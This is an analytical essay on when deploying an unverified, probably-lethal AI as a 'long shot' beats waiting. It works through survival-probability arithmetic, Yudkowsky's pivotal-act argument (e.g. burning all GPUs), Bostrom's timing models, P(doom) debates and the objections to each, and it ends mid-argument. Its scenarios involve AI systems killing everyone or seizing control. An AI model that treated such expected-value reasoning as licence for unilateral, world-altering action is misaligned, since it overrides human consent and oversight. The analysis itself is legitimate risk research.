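# How errors in near-zero survival estimates change the case for long-shot AI deployment

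## What is the choice between a long shot and waiting?

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect that companies or governments will build systems far more capable than any human, and that these systems will by default kill everyone. They expect this because alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, is difficult. People who think survival is very unlikely could take a long shot, which means deploying a powerful AI that nobody has verified and that they expect to fail, because it might prevent a catastrophe that otherwise looks almost certain. The alternative is waiting, which means not deploying now and leaves open a later deployment, a coordinated halt to AI development, and action by other developers.

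Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described a milder form of this dilemma, which he named the AI deployment problem. A developer who moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but one who moves too slowly may let someone less cautious deploy first. A long shot is the extreme case, in which even the cautious developer expects its own system to be lethal.

### Why anyone would deploy an AI that will probably fail

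Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, set out the premises most bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He argues that engineers usually learn from failures, but a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to learn from it, so developers have to succeed on what he calls the first critical try.

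He thinks restraint by one developer does not remove the danger, because suitable chips are everywhere and people keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers held back together, they would gain time, but the danger would return unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Building only weak, harmless systems does not help either, because somebody else will build a strong one.

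Yudkowsky concludes from this that whoever first has a powerful and aligned AI must use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. An action that ends the danger from everyone else's AI is usually called a pivotal act, and is usually imagined as carried out with powerful AI. His stock example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI systems. He does not recommend this. He offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take, and says he picked an example he could openly disown because people won't discuss the real candidates in public.

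Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines that surpass human intelligence, describes a gentler possibility. Bostrom imagined computer emulations of human minds that run 100,000 times faster than the originals. If the project running them had a six-month lead over its competitors, the emulations could spend the equivalent of 50,000 years working on how to control AI. If the project used its lead to take control of the whole field, the emulations could have as long as they liked.

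The plan is dangerous because it requires a system this powerful. Yudkowsky argues that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, because a system that could find and destroy every GPU on Earth could also kill everyone on Earth, and only a successful design would keep it from doing so. A pivotal act need not be a long shot, since a developer with a well-understood and reliable system could carry one out without gambling much. The long shot arises when a developer without such a system believes that rivals are close behind and considers letting the AI try anyway.

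Many people who worry about AI reject part of this argument, most often the claim that survival requires one decisive act rather than many smaller measures by many institutions. The premise about rivals has wider support. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but he argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that little would change if safety-minded people withdrew from AI development, because many of the other people developing AI do not want to slow down.

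Competition can also lead teams to gamble. Bostrom describes a simple model of a race in which each team chooses its level of safety precautions. A team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for those precautions. The team with the highest performance builds the first superintelligence, and its level of precautions determines how risky the machine is. If all teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium (when no team can do better by changing only its own choice) every team takes none. Differences in capability weaken this pressure, while extra competitors strengthen it. Teams that expect to lose everything they care about if they come second will take any risk needed to win.

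What a team stands to lose by waiting is a poor guide to what everyone else stands to lose. The last result seems to favor long shots because a team with nothing to lose gains from any chance of success. But humanity can still survive if that team loses the race and the winner happens to be careful or lucky.

A long shot resembles what American football calls a Hail Mary, a long pass thrown in desperation. Bostrom used the same phrase in *Superintelligence* for a different idea. He proposed giving an AI the goal of doing what superintelligences built by civilisations elsewhere in the universe would want it to do. Such a goal might be easier to program than human values, and some of those civilisations might have values close to ours. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) calls the approach a second-best to fall back on if nobody works out a better solution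 in time. Bostrom's aim is to choose an AI's goals so that a decent outcome becomes more likely, and he does not recommend launching a system that will probably fail. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in a note on the paper, found the name confusing because a Hail Mary pass is a desperate attempt, while Bostrom wanted a good chance of a small win.

### Two probabilities and a rule

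The choice depends on how two probabilities compare. The deployment success chance, *d*, is the probability that humanity survives if the developer deploys the system now. The baseline survival, *w*, is the probability that humanity survives if the developer does not deploy it now. The baseline covers everything that may happen later, including deploying the same system after another year of work.

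Success here means that humanity survives, which requires more than the AI behaving well when it is deployed. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of attempting its pivotal act without killing everyone and that, if it does so, the act has a 30% chance of holding off all the other dangerous AIs. If every other outcome is fatal, *d* is 10% of 30%, or 3%. If some failures would leave the world roughly as it was, *d* also includes the chance of surviving after such a failure.

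To compare the options one needs the idea of expected value. The expected value of an option is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of the probability of each outcome multiplied by its value. Give survival the value *V* and extinction the value zero. Then

expected value of deploying = *d* × *V* + (1 − *d*) × 0 = *dV*

expected value of waiting = *w* × *V* + (1 − *w*) × 0 = *wV*

and the difference between them is (*d* − *w*)*V*. As long as survival is better than extinction, *V* is positive, and the sign of the difference depends on *d* and *w* alone. If only survival counts, then, the rule is to deploy when *d* exceeds *w* and to wait when *w* exceeds *d*. When the two are equal, the options are equally good.

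The size of the stakes does not affect the choice. One person may count only the eight billion people now alive, while another also counts all the generations that could follow them. The second person's *V* is vastly larger, but *V* multiplies both *d* and *w*, so the two will make the same choice if they agree about those probabilities. Setting the value of extinction at zero does not affect the choice either. With any other value *E*, the difference becomes (*d* − *w*)(*V* − *E*), which has the same sign as long as *V* is greater than *E*.

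The rule assumes that survival is equally good however it comes about. If the world after a successful deployment were worth only half as much as the world after successful waiting, perhaps because a small group then controlled it, *d* would have to be more than twice *w* for deployment to be the better choice. The rule also ignores everything besides survival. Bostrom notes that people who care only about those already alive have a reason to hurry that is unrelated to extinction, since almost everyone now living will otherwise be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that went well might prolong their lives. An objection to deploying is that no developer has the right to gamble with everyone else's lives.

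The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Odds rise whenever the probability rises, and so do log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The option with the higher probability of survival therefore also has the higher odds and log-odds of survival.

Suppose a project's staff put *d* at 3%, or odds of about 1 to 32. They believe that switching the system on has a 97% chance of killing everyone. Under the simple rule, they should still go ahead if they put *w* below 3%, indefensible as that sounds. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed might put *w* at 1%, 5% or 10%. In conversation, all three estimates would pass for the same gloomy opinion, but only 1% is low enough to favor going ahead.

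### The odds that Yudkowsky said he would accept

Yudkowsky wrote in the introduction to *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal engineering task if it had less than a fifty percent chance of "killing more than one billion people".

He was explaining how little he demands of alignment, though out of context this can sound like a willingness to gamble on almost anything. He wrote that he was asking only for a significant chance that anyone survives at all, not for a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that matches human values exactly. He thought the field was not on course to deliver even that chance.

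The odds he named are also far better than those in the running example. A chance below 50% of killing more than a billion people means a chance above 50% of killing fewer. If the pivotal task also removes the danger from other AIs, *d* is above 50%, more than sixteen times the 3% in the example. So he does not endorse a 97% chance of failure in this passage. He does not rule one out either, because he does not state the worst odds he would accept or compare his figure with the chance of surviving without the deployment. By the simple rule, anyone who puts *w* at 1% should accept odds far worse than even.

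Yudkowsky then wrote that anyone who could get as far as an AI that is "less than roughly certain to kill everybody" could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If he is right, a developer whose 3% chance of success is real, and not just a hopeful guess, may be close to a much better chance, which would be a reason to keep working. He offers no evidence for this conjecture in the passage, and it would help only a developer who has time for the extra work.

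### Why near-certain doom does not settle the matter

Even if a person puts the chance of doom at 99%, either deploying or waiting could be better, because the forecast averages over both. If *q* is the probability that the developer deploys, and *d* and *w* are the chances of survival with deployment and with waiting, the overall chance of survival is *qd* + (1 − *q*)*w*. If *q* is one half, an overall chance of 1% fits a *d* of 1.8% and a *w* of 0.2%, which would make survival nine times as likely with deployment as with waiting. It fits the reverse equally well, in which case deploying instead of waiting would cut the chance of survival from 1.8% to 0.2%.

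There is some reason to expect the second pattern among committed pessimists. Yudkowsky thinks that other developers' AIs will kill everyone because nobody knows how to align a powerful system. A developer considering a long shot does not know how either. Its system is built with much the same methods and has to succeed on the first critical try at a task that demands dangerous abilities. A stronger belief that alignment is difficult lowers both *w* and *d*, and perhaps lowers *d* more, since waiting leaves open the chance that somebody finds a solution or that the pessimist is wrong. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that survival was "unattainable" and reports that his pessimism has stayed stable since. Someone with that outlook could consistently regard every long shot as worse than doing nothing.

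A pessimist should therefore favour deployment only if they believe that launching this system now gives humanity a better chance of survival than everything else that might happen put together. That belief could be justified by evidence about the particular case. For example, the developer may be much more careful than its rivals and have good evidence that one of them is weeks from launching something worse. General pessimism isn't enough. There is nothing to lose by deploying only if *w*, the chance of survival from waiting, is exactly zero. If *w* is 1% and *d*, the chance from deploying, is 0.2%, deployment destroys four fifths of humanity's remaining chance.

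Both *d* and *w* are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something, rather than measured frequencies. Someone who puts *d* at 3% considers survival after deployment exactly as likely as drawing a marked ball at random from a bag of 100 in which three are marked. An engineer can test a thousand valves to estimate how many in a batch will fail, but no one can launch an unverified AI a thousand times and count how often people survive. Evidence and argument can still make an estimate of *d* or *w* more or less reasonable.

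Well-informed people may hold very different estimates of *w*, the chance of survival if we wait. According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky puts roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity goes on being reckless. His figure is not quite an estimate of *w*, because it is a general forecast and things going well is a stricter condition than survival. But for anyone who did put *w* near 50%, a deployment with a 3% chance of success would mean giving up about 47 percentage points of survival. That person and a pessimist who puts *w* at 1% could accept the same decision rule and the same *d*, the deployment's chance of success, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to deploy.

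## How does the verdict change when baseline survival is 1%, 5% or 10%?

Suppose a developer's system has a 3% chance of success if deployed (*d*). The table compares deploying it with waiting, at three values of baseline survival (*w*). "Points" means percentage points.

| Survival if the developer waits (*w*) | Survival if the developer deploys (*d*) | Effect of deploying | Relative to the baseline | Better option |
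|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | +2 points | triples the chance | Deploy |
| 5% | 3% | −2 points | destroys 40% of the chance | Wait |
| 10% | 3% | −7 points | destroys 70% of the chance | Wait |

The third column also shows how much a wrong choice lowers the chance of survival. Waiting when *w* is 1% lowers it by 2 percentage points. Deploying lowers it by 2 points when *w* is 5% and by 7 when *w* is 10%. For the eight billion people now alive, a 2-point drop is an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 7-point drop is 560 million. These are averages, since in this simple model either everyone survives or nobody does.

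### Which long shots depend on the baseline

Other values of *d* give a different pattern.

| *d* | *w* = 1% | *w* = 5% | *w* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1 point (doubles the chance) | −3 points (destroys 60%) | −8 points (destroys 80%) |
| 7% | +6 points (seven times the chance) | +2 points (adds 40%) | −3 points (destroys 30%) |
| 20% | +19 points (twenty times the chance) | +15 points (four times the chance) | +10 points (doubles the chance) |

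A deployment with a 20% chance of success beats all three baselines, so people who disagree about the baseline can still agree to deploy. One with a 0.5% chance loses to all three. The verdict depends on the baseline only when *d* lies between the lowest and highest values of *w* that somebody takes seriously, as 2%, 3% and 7% do. At 2% or 3%, deploying is better only against the 1% baseline, while at 7% it is also better against the 5% baseline.

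Widening the range of baselines makes the verdict on more long shots depend on which baseline is used. The 20% deployment improves on baselines of 1%, 5% and 10%, but with a baseline of 50% it would destroy 60% of humanity's chance of survival.

### When the developer is unsure of the baseline

Few people would claim to know that the probability *w* is 1% and not 5%. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, explained what it means to be unsure of a probability, using failures of nuclear power plants as his example. He imagined a definitive number that a person would adopt as their probability if they learned it. Being unsure of a probability means being unsure what that number is.

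Suppose the developer considers several possible values of *w* and gives each a credence, or degree of confidence, with the credences adding up to 100%. The chance of surviving by waiting is then the mean of *w*, found by multiplying each value by its credence and adding the results. The simple rule still applies, with this mean in place of a single figure. If only survival counts and *d* is the same whichever value of *w* is right, the developer should deploy if *d* is above the mean and wait if it is below. Howard reached the same result for any decision that someone must make without further information. He rejected the suggestion to use the median, the value with half the probability on either side, instead.

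Unless the developer can learn more about *w* before choosing, the spread of the candidates matters only if it changes the mean. Howard found that the probability of a given number of occurrences in several similar trials depends on more than the mean, but the mean is enough for a single trial, such as humanity's survival.

### How sure of 1% one has to be

Take a developer who thinks *w* is either 1% or 10%, and let *p* be their credence in 1%. In percentage points, the mean of *w* is

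*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10 − 9*p*

Setting this equal to 3 gives *p* = 7/9, so the developer should deploy only if they are more than about 78% confident in the 1% figure. If the alternative to 1% is 5%, the mean is 5 − 4*p* and the break-even credence is 50%.

Comparing the losses from each mistake gives the same numbers. If the baseline is either 1% or 10%, deploying gains 2 percentage points in the first case, which has probability *p*, and loses 7 in the second, which has probability 1 − *p*. It therefore breaks even when 2*p* = 7(1 − *p*). If the baseline is either 1% or 5%, the possible gain and loss are both 2 points, so deploying makes sense if the developer thinks 1% is more likely.

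Doctors make the same sort of calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) review a rule that Pauker and Kassirer proposed almost fifty years earlier. Under this rule, a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. For the developer, a baseline of 1% corresponds to disease, and deploying corresponds to treating. Waiting by mistake loses 2 points and deploying by mistake loses 7, so *r* is 2/7 and the threshold is again 7/9.

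The harm from medical mistakes is often hard to put into numbers, so Nixon and colleagues start with the probability *p* and calculate (1 − *p*)/*p*, the value that *r* must exceed to justify treatment. In one of their cases, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Treatment makes sense only if failing to treat her would be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They think it would not be, and recommend watchful waiting. By the same calculation, a developer who is 60% confident in the 1% baseline should deploy only if waiting by mistake would be more than two thirds as bad as deploying by mistake. It is only two sevenths as bad, so this developer should wait, despite thinking that deployment is probably the better option.

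Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the rule assumes the value of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability of disease. The 7/9 figure likewise assumes that the possible gain and loss stay at 2 and 7 points as the developer's confidence changes. Evidence that alignment is harder than expected might make the developer more confident in the 1% baseline and also lower *d*. If *d* fell to 2%, deploying could gain only 1 point and lose 8, and the developer would need to be 89% confident in the 1% figure.

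### Why a small chance of a better baseline matters so much

Someone can think 1% is the most likely baseline and still have a mean above 3%. Suppose they assign 60% credence to a baseline of 1%, 25% to 5% and 15% to 10%. The mean is 0.6% + 1.25% + 1.5%, or 3.35%. The most likely value and the median are both 1%, which would favour deployment, but at the mean, waiting gives the better chance of survival.

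The higher values raise the mean so much because *w* cannot fall below zero. An estimate of 1% can be too high by at most one percentage point, but it could be too low by dozens. Even someone who is 70% sure that waiting offers no chance of survival has a mean of 3% if they give the other 30% to a baseline of 10%, so they have no reason to prefer a 3% long shot to waiting.

A small credence in a much higher baseline has the same effect. Suppose a pessimist who otherwise believes the baseline is 1% allows some chance that it is 50%. The mean reaches 3% once that chance is 2/49, or about 4%, so the pessimist has to be about 96% sure that the 50% figure is wrong to favour deployment.

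Whether pessimists should wait depends on what their 1% stands for. If it is their overall estimate, it already allows for the chance that their view of AI is mistaken, so 1% is the mean and the 3% long shot is better. Averaging in the optimists' figures would count that doubt twice. But if 1% is their estimate assuming their main argument for doom is correct, they still have to include the chance that it fails. If they give that a one in four chance, and *w* would then be 10%, their mean is 3.25% and they should wait. The 3% for *d* must also be an overall estimate, or the comparison will be biased against deployment.

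### The same numbers stated as doom

People usually state forecasts like these as P(doom), the probability of catastrophe. The three baselines are then 99%, 95% and 90%, and the long shot is 97%. Moving from 99% to 95% lowers P(doom) by only about 4% of its original value, but makes survival five times as likely. Moving from 99% to 90% lowers it by about 9% and makes survival ten times as likely. Someone who says only that P(doom) is "well over 90%" hasn't said whether they put it above or below 97%, which this decision depends on.

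Using the probability of doom instead of survival also makes it easy to get the arithmetic wrong. In an online discussion of *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant claimed that cutting doom from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would both multiply the expected value of the future by ten. Both changes add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, but only the second multiplies expected value by ten, because it raises survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises survival from 90% to 99%, which multiplies expected value by 1.1.

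### When a rough P(doom) is good enough

One contributor argued in a post that it makes little practical difference where P(doom) lies between 1% and 99%. The contributor thought that even a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers seem less likely to cause one. People who work on AI safety would also want to pursue much the same projects at 1% as at 99%, since they need to try as many things as they can, and quickly.

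The claim about priorities depends on the other risks really being below 1%, which one commenter questioned. If they are, a rough figure is enough to put AI at the top of the list. The claim about projects is sound for work that adds to humanity's existing chance of survival. If alignment research raises that chance by half a percentage point, the gain is the same whether the baseline *w* is 1% or 90%, because *w* cancels out when comparing doing the research with not doing it. A long shot is an exception because it replaces the baseline. The developer gives up all of *w* in exchange for *d*, so *w* does not cancel.

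The contributor challenged readers to name a project that they would firmly exclude if P(doom) were 1–10% but include if it were 90–99%. The 3% long shot nearly fits. Deploying would cut survival from 90% to 3% if P(doom) were 10%, but raise it from 1% to 3% if P(doom) were 99%. The fit is imperfect only because deploying would still lower survival if P(doom) were between 90% and 97%.

A commenter suggested that only precision beyond an order of magnitude is unimportant, and the contributor agreed that this was a better way to put it. Even this weaker claim fails for the long shot. Doom probabilities of 90% and 99% are of the same order of magnitude, even though they imply survival chances of 10% and 1%. Estimating survival to the nearest order of magnitude would separate 1% from 10%, but not reliably 2% from 4%, which lead to opposite verdicts when *d* is 3%.

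The estimate also matters for choices other than long shots. A commenter who works on setting priorities replied that such forecasts can determine whether an intervention helps or harms, and gave racing to build AGI and delaying deployment for safety tests as examples. The commenter also quoted a passage by Karnofsky, which appears in full in *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*. Karnofsky wrote that good arguments for alignment being very hard would justify spending heavily on persuading people to coordinate, while good arguments against that view could justify speeding up the countries and companies most likely to act wisely. Choosing between these opposing policies takes only a broad judgment of how hard alignment is, while the case for a long shot can depend on one or two percentage points.

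Another reply in the discussion was that a P(doom) above 1% is enough to determine which interventions are good, because in a perfect world even a 1% chance of extinction would make companies and governments very cautious. This is a strong reason not to rush when waiting is fairly safe, but it is much less useful to a developer who thinks waiting will probably be fatal too, because neither option is then obviously the cautious one.

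*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether decision-makers need to know P(doom) to an order of magnitude or only whether it is above some threshold. For a long shot with a known *d*, the developer needs to know only whether the mean of *w* is above or below *d*. The post expresses uncertainty about whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith's recommendations changed when he raised his own estimate of doom from about 5% to more than 10%. For a 3% long shot, a move from 5% to somewhat above 10% would not change the verdict, because survival would still be close to 90%. A change of similar size from 99% to 94% would reverse it, because survival would rise from 1% to 6%.

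Some people may not be able to give an exact figure honestly. The contributor who shared a short essay by Yudkowsky as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommended that most people state a range instead. A range of 4% to 10% for survival by waiting would rule out the 3% long shot. A range of 1% to 10% would not, because its mean could be above or below 3%. The mean is 5.5% if every value is equally likely, but 1.9% for someone who gives 90% credence to the bottom of the range and 10% to the top.

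## Do ratios or differences matter when both chances are small?

If humanity's chance of survival is 1% without deployment and 3% with it, deployment triples the chance but adds only two percentage points. The ratio makes deployment sound far more worthwhile than the difference does. The difference between two tiny chances is always tiny, but that does not mean a pessimist should look only at the ratio.

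For a single choice in which only survival counts, the ratio and the difference always give the same answer. If *w* is above zero, *d*/*w* is greater than 1 exactly when *d* − *w* is greater than 0. But the two numbers are useful for different things.

The ratio of the two chances is the factor by which the developer can overestimate the larger one before the decision changes. If the developer estimates *d* at 3% and *w* at 1%, deploying is right unless it has overestimated *d* by a factor of more than three. If it estimates *w* at 5% instead, waiting is right unless it has overestimated *w* by a factor of more than about 1.7. At 10%, that factor is about 3.3. The difference between *d* and *w* is two percentage points in both the 1% and 5% cases, but it takes a larger proportional error to change the decision in the 1% case.

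An error that multiplies both chances by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged, so the developer can be badly wrong about humanity's prospects and still choose correctly. Suppose the developer thinks nobody will survive unless alignment is fairly easy, and puts the chance that it is easy at 10%. If it is easy, the developer thinks deploying has a 30% chance of success and waiting has a 10% chance. This makes *d* 3% and *w* 1%. If the chance that alignment is easy were really 2%, *d* would be 0.6% and *w* 0.2%, and deploying would still be three times as likely to save everyone.

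The difference between two chances of survival measures how much expected value is at stake. Raising the chance from 1% to 3% saves 160 million lives in expectation. Raising it from 0.001% to 0.003% also triples it, but saves only 160,000. Raising it from 28% to 30% saves 160 million again, although it multiplies the chance by only 1.07. Anyone who has to give something up for the improvement needs to know the difference in percentage points.

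The ratio also depends on whether one counts survival or doom. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 3% triples it but cuts the chance of doom by only about 2%, from 99% to 97%. The difference is two percentage points either way. When one counts doom, a small relative error is also enough to remove the advantage. If a developer estimates the risk of deploying directly at 97% and the true figure is 99%, the estimate is only about 2% too low, but the advantage is gone.

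Expected-value theory gives no special weight to tripling the chance of survival, because the ratio of expected values depends on the arbitrary value assigned to extinction. Suppose the chance of survival is 3% with deployment and 1% with waiting. If extinction scores 0 and survival 100, the expected values of deploying and waiting are 3 and 1. If extinction scores 50 and survival 150, they are 53 and 51. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.04, while the difference is still 2.

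### How people judge proportions and small chances

In psychology, proportion dominance is the tendency to judge a benefit by the share of a problem it solves and neglect its absolute size. In *Rational Actors or Rational Fools*, Slovic, Finucane, Peters and colleagues (2002) asked students to rate their support for buying airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. They told one group that the equipment would save 150 lives, and other groups that it would save 98%, 95%, 90% or 85% of 150 lives at risk. Average support was 10.4 for saving 150 lives and 13.6 for saving 98% of them. Support averaged 10.9 even in the 85% group, whose equipment would save fewer than 130 people.

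Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic, Johnson and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year. For the same grant, it was 100,000, about eleven times as many, when the disease killed 290,000.

Someone with this bias would probably much prefer a plan that "triples our chance of survival" to one that "removes 2% of the danger", even though both describe the 3% long shot against a 1% baseline. This is an extrapolation, because participants in these experiments weren't choosing between chances of extinction.

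People also treat small probabilities differently from large ones. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered 66 people a hypothetical choice between a 45% chance of winning 6,000 Israeli pounds and a 90% chance of winning 3,000. The two gambles have the same expected value, and 86% of participants chose the likelier prize. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both probabilities by 450, giving a 0.1% chance of 6,000 and a 0.2% chance of 3,000. This time 73% chose the larger prize, even though the smaller one was still twice as likely. A pessimist who regards both 1% and 3% as "almost no hope" may likewise choose the more exciting plan without asking which chance is larger.

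In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), which presents a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to the choices of 25 graduate students to estimate how much weight a probability carries in a decision. On that curve, a 1% chance of a gain has a weight of about 5.5% and a 3% chance has a weight of about 10%. The ratio between them shrinks from 3 to 1.8, but 3% still outweighs 1%, so this kind of distortion would not change which option looks better when both are gambles on survival. It could easily do so when one option is a gamble and the other is close to certain.

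### What people give up by deploying

Waiting can give people years of ordinary life even if it ends badly. If we count those years, a long-shot deployment can triple the chance of survival and still be worse than waiting.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He looks only at the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He argues that the launch resembles risky surgery for a fatal disease more than Russian roulette, because everyone now living will die anyway without a drastic advance in medicine. The average person has about 40 years left. If a successful superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If *x* is the risk of failure, launching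 raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* has to be below about 97.1%. Any chance of success above 2.9% is therefore enough, and the 3% long shot just passes, with an expected 42 years against 40.

The threshold depends heavily on how much people would gain from a successful launch. If life afterward were also twice as good, a 1.4% chance of success would be enough. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, Bostrom finds that the launch would need a two in three chance of success.

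Bostrom's comparison leaves out the possibility of launching a better system later. To include it, suppose waiting gives a chance *s* of a safe launch later, people otherwise live out their 40 years, and nobody dies during the delay. Waiting is then worth 1,400*s* + 40(1 − *s*) years.

| Chance of a safe launch later | Expected years if people wait | Success chance needed to launch now | Lead needed over the later chance |
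|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2.9% | 2.9 points |
| 1% | 53.6 | 3.8% | 2.8 points |
| 5% | 108 | 7.7% | 2.7 points |
| 10% | 176 | 12.6% | 2.6 points |

Even a 1% chance of a safe launch later is enough to rule out the 3% long shot. An immediate launch needs almost the same lead in every row, because that lead has to make up for roughly the same 40 years, but the ratio it needs falls from 3.8 in the second row to less than 1.3 in the last.

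The better choice can therefore differ between two cases with the same ratio. Launching at a 3% chance instead of waiting for a 1% chance gains two percentage points, worth 28 years of life expectancy, but loses 39.6 years that people would otherwise have had, so waiting is better. If the chances are 30% and 10%, launching is better because it gains 20 points, worth 280 years, and loses 36 years.

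A pessimist about AI will object that people who wait won't get their 40 years, because somebody else's AI will kill them first. If waiting brings a 1% chance of a safe launch and otherwise a shorter life, the 3% long shot is better when that shorter life averages less than about 28 years. On this measure, someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years should deploy, while someone who expects it in fifty should wait, even though the simple rule, which counts only humanity's survival, would still favor deploying. If the chance of a safe launch later is 5% or 10%, waiting is better however soon the catastrophe comes, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years and 3% is only 42.

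The 2.9% threshold also assumes that every year of life is worth the same. Bostrom drops this assumption in his later models. One uses a curve from health economics on which each extra year adds less value than the one before. Applying that curve to 40 and 1,400 years raises the required chance of success from 2.9% to about 7%. Discounting future years has a much bigger effect. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years counts as about 18 and one of 1,400 as about 33, so an immediate launch needs a 56% chance of success to beat never launching. The 3% long shot would fall short even if life after the launch were ten times as good, which would lower the threshold to 5.6%.

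*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion. It asks how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth from AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. With realistic risk aversion, the planner may prefer to do without such AI if the extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero. This changes only if the benefit people get from growing richer has no upper limit. But a planner who declines the AI keeps a civilization that still grows, though more slowly. A developer who expects rivals to destroy that civilization does not have this alternative, so the finding is a much weaker argument against gambling to survive than against gambling for wealth.

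### Whether a longer life expectancy justifies the risk

One objection to Bostrom's result is that a gain in life expectancy does not make a 97% risk of extinction acceptable. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. The calculation therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would call that plan monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse, because the plan would at least leave survivors who could have descendants.

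In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and counts how well people live but ignores most of what they want. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for a thousand-year life, would dismiss the question instead of answering 95%, 20% or even 1%, though he offers no survey. He also points out that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

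Readers raised similar complaints in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit argued that people want things a count of life-years misses, such as happy children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. A third pointed out that failure could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used an obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. Any chance of that would raise the success rate needed to justify a launch.

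Bostrom replies that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy under its assumptions. He says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he studied it because it may be part of a more complete view. He also thought that working out the consequences of a launch did not settle who should decide on it, just as a patient can consult an analysis of an operation and still have the final say.

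This answers the charge that he recommends a 97% risk. It also means that a developer cannot justify deployment with the 2.9% threshold alone. The developer would also have to show that life expectancy is the right measure, that no better option will come along later, and that it has the right to risk everyone else's lives.

### When to stop waiting

So far the choice has been between launching now and one alternative. Ratios become much more useful when a developer can launch at any time and has to decide how long to wait. In Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom summarizes in a footnote, the developer weighs the danger of launching against the danger that builds up during the delay.

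Let *S*(*T*) be the chance that humanity lasts until time *T* without a launch, and *p*(*T*) the chance of success if the developer launches then. If a launch is the only way to survive in the long run, planning to launch at time *T* gives humanity an overall chance of *S*(*T*)*p*(*T*). The hazard *h* is the rate per year at which catastrophe strikes in the meantime, so *S* falls by *hS* a year. Writing *p*′ for the yearly increase in *p*, the overall chance changes at a rate of

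*Sp*′ − *hSp* = *S*(*p*′ − *hp*)

This is positive when *p*′/*p* is greater than *h*. The developer should wait while the chance of success has a proportional growth rate above the hazard rate, and launch once it falls to the hazard rate.

Whether an improvement of one percentage point a year justifies waiting depends on the current chance of success. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year, so humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting the year. If the chance of success is 3% now and will be 4% next year, the extra point increases it by a third, and waiting a year raises the overall chance of survival from 3% to about 3.6%. If the chance of success is 50% now and will be 51% next year, the extra point increases it by only a fiftieth, and waiting lowers the overall chance of survival from 50% to about 46%.

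This is the simple rule again, where *d* is the chance of success today and *w* is the chance of lasting until a later launch multiplied by the chance that launch succeeds. The ratio is useful because it shows how much danger a given rate of progress can outweigh, without putting a value on survival.

### What "10% safer each year" means

When the chance of success is 3%, the timing rule depends heavily on how safety improves. Suppose two members of a project both say their work makes the system 10% safer each year. One means that the risk of failure falls by 10% a year, and the other that the odds of success rise by 10% a year.

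If the risk of failure falls from 97% at a rate of 10% a year, the chance of success initially rises by 9.7 percentage points a year. That is 3.2 times the current 3% chance, so deploying now is right only if the hazard rate for a catastrophe is above about 3.2 a year. A hazard can be greater than 1 because it is a rate. At 3.2, the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 96%.

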